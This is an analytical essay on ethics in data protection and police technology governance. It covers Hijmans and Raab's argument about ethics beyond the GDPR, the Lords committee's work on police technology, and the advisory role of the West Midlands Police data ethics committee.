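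The CitySounds project put microphones in a public park for five months to record bats, birds and traffic. The microphones could also pick up passers-by talking. After consulting the group and the university's data protection officer, the team published its privacy assessment, set up a complaints procedure, and filtered or scrambled speech before sharing any recordings. An outside expert tested the scrambling. Members of the group and others still thought the team should have consulted more park users. By then the funding had ended, and nobody had a principled way to decide what would count as a representative sample of park users.

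These experiences informed a working list of nine principles and seven procedures. Domínguez and colleagues acknowledge that proper consultation needs time and skilled staff, which short projects rarely have. If it comes too early, users have nothing definite to react to, and if it comes too late, the engineers have already made the main decisions. The university had ethics committees for research but no formal ethics review for its management and services, which included the library and office projects. The group later became inactive when the university reorganised. The article gives good evidence that ethical questions can reveal problems that a legal assessment misses, but much weaker evidence that an organisation will keep asking them.

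### Legal and moral responsibility

Hijmans and Raab's concession about fines raises an objection. If a regulator is unlikely to punish ethical failings that go beyond the law, a company might ask why it should care about them.

Much ethical judgement falls within the law. A company that treats people unfairly when processing their data breaches Article 5 of the GDPR, and one that relies on legitimate interests when people's rights should have prevailed has no legal basis for its processing. Both breaches carry fines in the GDPR's higher band, up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Hijmans and Raab add that under Article 83 an authority must consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent, which they connect to the company's good will. This can change the size of a fine, but only after the authority has found a breach.

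Some lawful conduct will still be wrong. Hijmans and Raab distinguish who is legally liable for a decision from who is morally responsible for it. The invented gym's manager could be to blame for taking advantage of forgetful members even if no authority would fine the gym. They admit that whether a company's legal responsibility should extend to such choices is an issue "without an obvious solution". There is at least one good reason for limiting fines to breaches of the law: companies could not predict what a regulator would punish if it enforced ethical standards that nobody had written into law.

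### The "ethification" of data protection

Van Dijk and Casiraghi (2020) make a more damaging criticism in *The “Ethification” of Privacy and Data Protection Law in the European Union*. "Ethification" is their word for the spread of ethical language, experts and committees through policy. They borrow the idea of "boundary work" from the sociologist Thomas Gieryn, who studied how scientists draw a line between science and other activities when they want authority, and blur such lines when it suits another purpose. Van Dijk and Casiraghi think that the promoters of ethics similarly present it as going beyond the law when they want to show that it is needed, but turn to legal texts when they have to say what it is based on.

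Van Dijk and Casiraghi's clearest example is a 2018 guidance note for researchers seeking EU funding, which warns that legally permissible research is not necessarily ethical. But the note's examples of "higher ethics risks" are largely the GDPR's own high-risk activities, and one of its remedies is a data protection impact assessment. Van Dijk and Casiraghi could not find what ethics had added. They fear that ethics reviewers without legal training will replace a proper legal check with a "watered down" one, and that people will lose protection the GDPR already gave them. They also reject the common argument that ethics can keep up with technology when law can't, because ethical ideas need revision too and a company that writes its own principles avoids the democratic procedures that make law slow.

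Part of this criticism applies to Hijmans and Raab. They describe data protection impact assessments as having an ethical dimension, without saying precisely where the legal task ends. But EU legislators had already blurred that boundary by making fairness a legal requirement, which nobody can apply without some view of what is fair. Hijmans and Raab also insist on compliance with the law, so a weaker legal check would defeat their purpose.

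Wright and Raab's wider assessments give a more practical answer because they list specific concerns beyond data protection, such as intrusions on the body and harms to groups. An organisation could have a data protection specialist complete the legal assessment, then address these concerns separately. In the Edinburgh office, the legal part would have recorded that the sensors captured no personal data, and the ethical part would have recorded that many staff were uneasy about having them near their desks.

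## Who should make the ethical judgements

An organisation that has written down its employees' unease about desk sensors still has to decide whether to remove them, and the managers who wanted the sensors are hardly neutral. Hijmans and Raab end their article by asking who should take the lead in judgements of this kind. They divide the work among four groups:

- Organisations that use personal data judge their own conduct, as part of their accountability.
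- Industry and civil society help to shape standards that apply more widely. If business takes the lead, it should involve the others.
- Ethics committees, for a sector, a country or a region such as the EU, develop or even adopt standards, and give guidance on particular cases.
- Data protection authorities keep their full role and work out how ethics should affect the way they apply the law, perhaps with a committee to advise them.

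Hijmans and Raab call these "a few observations" and decline to develop a model. They don't discuss who would appoint a committee, who would pay for it, or what would happen if a company ignored its advice.

Hijmans and Raab doubt that data protection authorities can set ethical standards alone, even though they are expert, independent of government and used to giving guidance. Ethical judgements require a view of good and bad on which people often disagree, and many of the questions go beyond data protection. The GDPR offers the authorities little guidance, since its own ethical standards are not specific enough and it aims both to protect rights and to let data move freely. Hijmans and Raab also suggest that the European Data Protection Supervisor may have recognised the problem when it set up its Ethics Advisory Group. This is weak evidence, because an authority can have many reasons for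 seeking outside advice. A stronger reason for doubt is that the same body would write moral rules and punish companies for breaking them.

### Independence and public opinion

Hijmans and Raab argue that people's protection from surveillance should not depend on the politics of the day or on a majority's belief that safety comes first. They think this applies even more strongly to ethics, so ethical standards should be set at a distance from government. But they also say that standards need wide agreement about good and bad, so they want industry and civil society to take part. These two aims are hard to combine, and they don't say what should happen if a broad consultation favours the more intrusive option.

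Part of the difficulty disappears if participants contribute knowledge and arguments instead of votes. Residents of a heavily policed estate can tell a committee how repeated searches affect their lives without the rest of the city voting on their rights. But someone still has to choose the committee's members, and people who disagree with its standards may ask what right it has to impose them. The problem is smaller if the committee only advises, although its advice may then have no effect. Organised interests can also dominate a consultation, because a technology company can pay staff to attend every meeting and a tenants' group usually can't.

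Raab's own seats on such bodies appear in a speaker biography for CPDP, a European data protection conference:

- the Data Ethics Group of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, as co-chair;
- the Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group, which advises the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry;
- Police Scotland's Independent Ethics Advisory Panel;
- the Scottish Government's expert group on digital identity.

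He was also part of the University of Edinburgh's group on connected sensors, so he writes about ethics committees as a participant. He knows better than most academics how they work, and may have more reason to think them worthwhile.

### Raab's evidence on police technology

On 22 June 2021 Raab gave evidence in a personal capacity to the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee, which was beginning an inquiry into new technologies in the justice system. The transcript is *New technologies and the application of the law* (2021). The other witnesses were Sylvie Delacroix, whose article with Ben Wagner proposed professional bodies for computing, and Carole McCartney, a law professor at Northumbria University who studies forensic science and biometrics.

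None of the three could say exactly what the police were using. Raab mentioned live facial recognition, drones and searches of mobile phones, as well as the use or trial of voice, gait and emotion recognition. When a member asked whether such tools worked, he said there was little good research to support either the claims of success or the allegations of injustice. Much of the research came from American cities and might not apply in Britain. He wanted to know what less intrusive or cheaper methods the police could use instead. He also wanted to examine each claimed benefit separately, because measurable financial savings tend to take precedence over other benefits.

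Raab called data protection law "a pretty good start" on ethics but said he "would not stop there". He would also look at harm to society, discrimination, and the use of sources such as material scraped from social media. Delacroix said that predictive tools often use arrests as a stand-in for crimes, although most crimes never lead to an arrest and the police arrest people from some ethnic groups disproportionately. A narrow check on data handling could miss this problem, because a force could keep accurate and secure arrest records and still get unfair predictions from them. Raab agreed with McCartney that no general list of principles would settle such cases, because so much depends on context.

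Technology changes quickly, and Raab thought that writing one law for computers and another for facial recognition would be "the wrong route". He preferred to regulate purposes and activities, such as predicting a particular kind of crime. Police can use facial recognition to scan a crowd for wanted people or to compare a burglar's image with custody photographs. The first use affects thousands of passers-by and the second far fewer people, so a single rule would suit one of them badly. A law on facial recognition would also not cover a system that identified people in the same crowd by their walk.

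Raab acknowledged that general rules are hard to apply to specific cases. An officer in a police van needs to know whom to look for and how close a match must be before stopping someone, and it is hard to derive either from a broad principle. Some of that detail will always be specific to a technology, but it can go into regulations or codes under a general law, where it is easier to revise.

McCartney was more concerned with enforcement. "You can write codes of practice until the cows come home", she told the committee, but they achieve nothing if nobody checks whether the police follow them. She wanted someone to take responsibility, and suggested starting with the National Police Chiefs' Council because she was reluctant to create another body. Delacroix thought it dangerous to turn to legal questions before society had decided what it wanted from these tools. For example, a prediction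 of gun violence can be used to send more officers or to ask respected local people to mediate.

Delacroix's order makes sense for a tool that nobody has built yet. But the police were already using many of these technologies, and people caught up in a faulty system could not wait for a national debate. Raab's starting point is practical because data protection law already applies and has a regulator. McCartney's warning is similar to Raab and Hijmans's case for enforceable law.

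The committee also asked how the public should be involved. Raab did not find surveys particularly helpful and preferred citizens' juries, in which a small group hears evidence and discusses it before giving an opinion. He admitted that public opinion might conflict with "what might be regarded as the ethical approach", and called this a dilemma without offering a solution. McCartney could not see who was supposed to receive and act on the results of a citizens' inquiry that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, had recently run.

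At the end of the session, Raab said the companies that sell police technology were very persuasive, and thought the committee should examine whether their relationship with the police was "a little bit too hand in glove". The police might be unable to evaluate a supplier's claims when deciding what to buy. This is a problem for his and Hijmans's division of labour, which begins with organisations judging their own conduct, because a force can't make a sound ethical judgement about a product if its main source of information is the seller.

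### The Lords report and the government's answer

The committee published its report, *Technology rules?*, on 30 March 2022. It had heard of "dubious selling practices" and of untested claims about products, according to UK Parliament's *Police use of advanced technologies must not undermine human rights* (2022). It had also counted more than 30 public bodies, initiatives and programmes with some role in governing these technologies. SCL's *Justice and Home Affairs Committee publishes report on new technologies* (2022) summarises the recommendations, which included:

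- an Act of Parliament containing general principles, with minimum standards in detailed regulations;
- an independent national body to certify each tool before the police use it;
- a compulsory register of algorithms, with penalties for incomplete entries;
- compulsory impact assessments, open to public scrutiny;
- a national data ethics body with a basis in statute, and more local or regional ethics committees.

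The first of these resembles the mix of general law and specific guidance that Raab had described, but the committee heard many other witnesses, so it can't be credited to him. Certification would also have addressed his worry about suppliers, since each force would no longer have to test a company's claims itself.

The government rejected most of this. In a Lords debate on 28 November 2022, recorded in Hansard's *Technology Rules* (2022), the Home Office minister Lord Sharpe said that ministers were "not presently persuaded" by the overall recommendations. He thought that compulsory transparency rules could become a box-ticking exercise and that certificates could create false confidence. He also thought that a statutory ethics panel might reduce democratic oversight by overriding local decisions and locally elected officials. Baroness Hamwee, who chaired the committee, had told the Home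 Secretary that its members were "disheartened" by the government's written response.

Lord Sharpe's democratic argument deserves an answer because elected police and crime commissioners oversee most forces in England and Wales. But it applies more strongly to the certifying body, which could have kept a tool out of use, than to the ethics body, which the committee wanted for scrutiny and advice. A statute can protect a panel's budget and independence without giving it a veto. Lord Hunt, a Conservative member of the committee, also doubted that the commissioners provided meaningful accountability. According to Hansard, he thought they lacked the expertise and, given the low turnout at some of their elections, the authority.

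### The rules in 2026

At the start of 2026, England and Wales still had no statute specifically about police facial recognition. Forces relied on their common law powers, within limits set by human rights, equality and data protection law. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition was unlawful, partly because its policies left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The College of Policing, the professional body for the police, issued national guidance on those two points in 2022.

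The government has since moved towards the Lords committee's position. From December 2025 to February 2026, the Home Office consulted on a dedicated legal framework and a new oversight body. Its proposals covered facial recognition and similar technologies, including systems that infer people's emotions, so they were less tied to a single technology than Raab might have feared. A January 2026 white paper on police reform proposed a national centre for AI in policing and a public register of the AI tools that forces use. But neither the consultation nor the white paper binds any police force, and until Parliament legislates, much still depends on guidance and on whatever advice a force chooses to take.

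### Advice without a veto in the West Midlands

West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham and the surrounding area, has taken such advice since 2019. Its police and crime commissioner set up a data ethics committee, the first of its kind in UK policing, to examine projects from the force's Data Analytics Lab. The members are volunteers with backgrounds in subjects such as law, data science and human rights, along with representatives of the community and the police. They meet every three months and publish most of their papers. They can ask for more information or advise the force to approve, change or reject a project. The chief constable and the commissioner make the decisions.

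The committee's chair, the legal scholar Marion Oswald, recounts that it reviewed 18 projects in its first 18 months. In *A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI*, Oswald (2022) describes its advice against Most Serious Violence, a model that a national policing project had developed to predict who would commit serious violence. The model's precision was 38% at best, so at least 62 of every 100 people it flagged would have been flagged wrongly. The committee also saw too few safeguards against coercive police action towards those people.

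The project did not go ahead, partly because of the committee's objections. Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*, interviewed 26 people: ten committee members, six from the police and the lab, and ten community representatives. They also learned that the lab had changed a model for predicting which offenders would move on to more harmful crimes. After the committee raised concerns, the lab removed records of stop and search where officers had found nothing. One police interviewee said that removing data in this way had not made the model less accurate. Data scientists had also begun to anticipate the committee's questions when planning new work.

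Advice can therefore have influence without a veto. One police interviewee complained that finished tools were going unused because colleagues were waiting for permission, which the committee had no power to give or refuse. Some officers thought the committee strayed into operational matters when it asked what the police would do with a prediction. Committee members replied, reasonably, that they could not judge the ethics of a prediction without knowing its consequences.

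The study also found that no public document systematically recorded whether the force had followed the committee's advice, and that there was no clear procedure for bringing a tool back for review once it was in use. The precision of the model for predicting more harmful crimes fell after initial testing, to 38% in figures for 2021 and 2022, but the committee's minutes record no comment on this. Community representatives were often unsure what the committee did, and some feared that they knew too little about technology to contribute. Raab hopes that public deliberation can improve these judgements, but this would require more than a few seats for local residents.

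Oswald and one other author of the 2024 study sit on the committee, although colleagues with no direct link to it analysed the interviews with its members and the lab. Kayser-Bril's *An English police force created its own ethics committee* reports that outside critics doubt the committee is a strong enough counterweight to the force. Oswald's 2022 blog post, *Lord Geidt and the wild west of policing technology governance*, attributes the committee's existence to a supportive culture within the force. A chief constable who sets up a committee is probably more willing than most to listen to one, so its successes are weak evidence of how a reluctant force would behave.

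A committee veto would be one remedy, but it would let unelected volunteers overrule a chief constable who has to answer for failures to prevent violence. A more modest remedy would be to require the chief constable to publish reasons for rejecting the committee's advice. The chief constable would still decide, and the public could see what the committee had recommended and judge the explanation. Oswald and colleagues recommend a similar measure, keeping a record of how the advice affected each project and publishing it where appropriate.

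The committee is now called the Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel, according to Police Professional's *Who governs the algorithm?* Its advice is still not binding. In November 2025 the government announced that it would abolish police and crime commissioners in 2028, so whoever takes over the commissioner's work in the West Midlands will have to decide whether to keep the panel.
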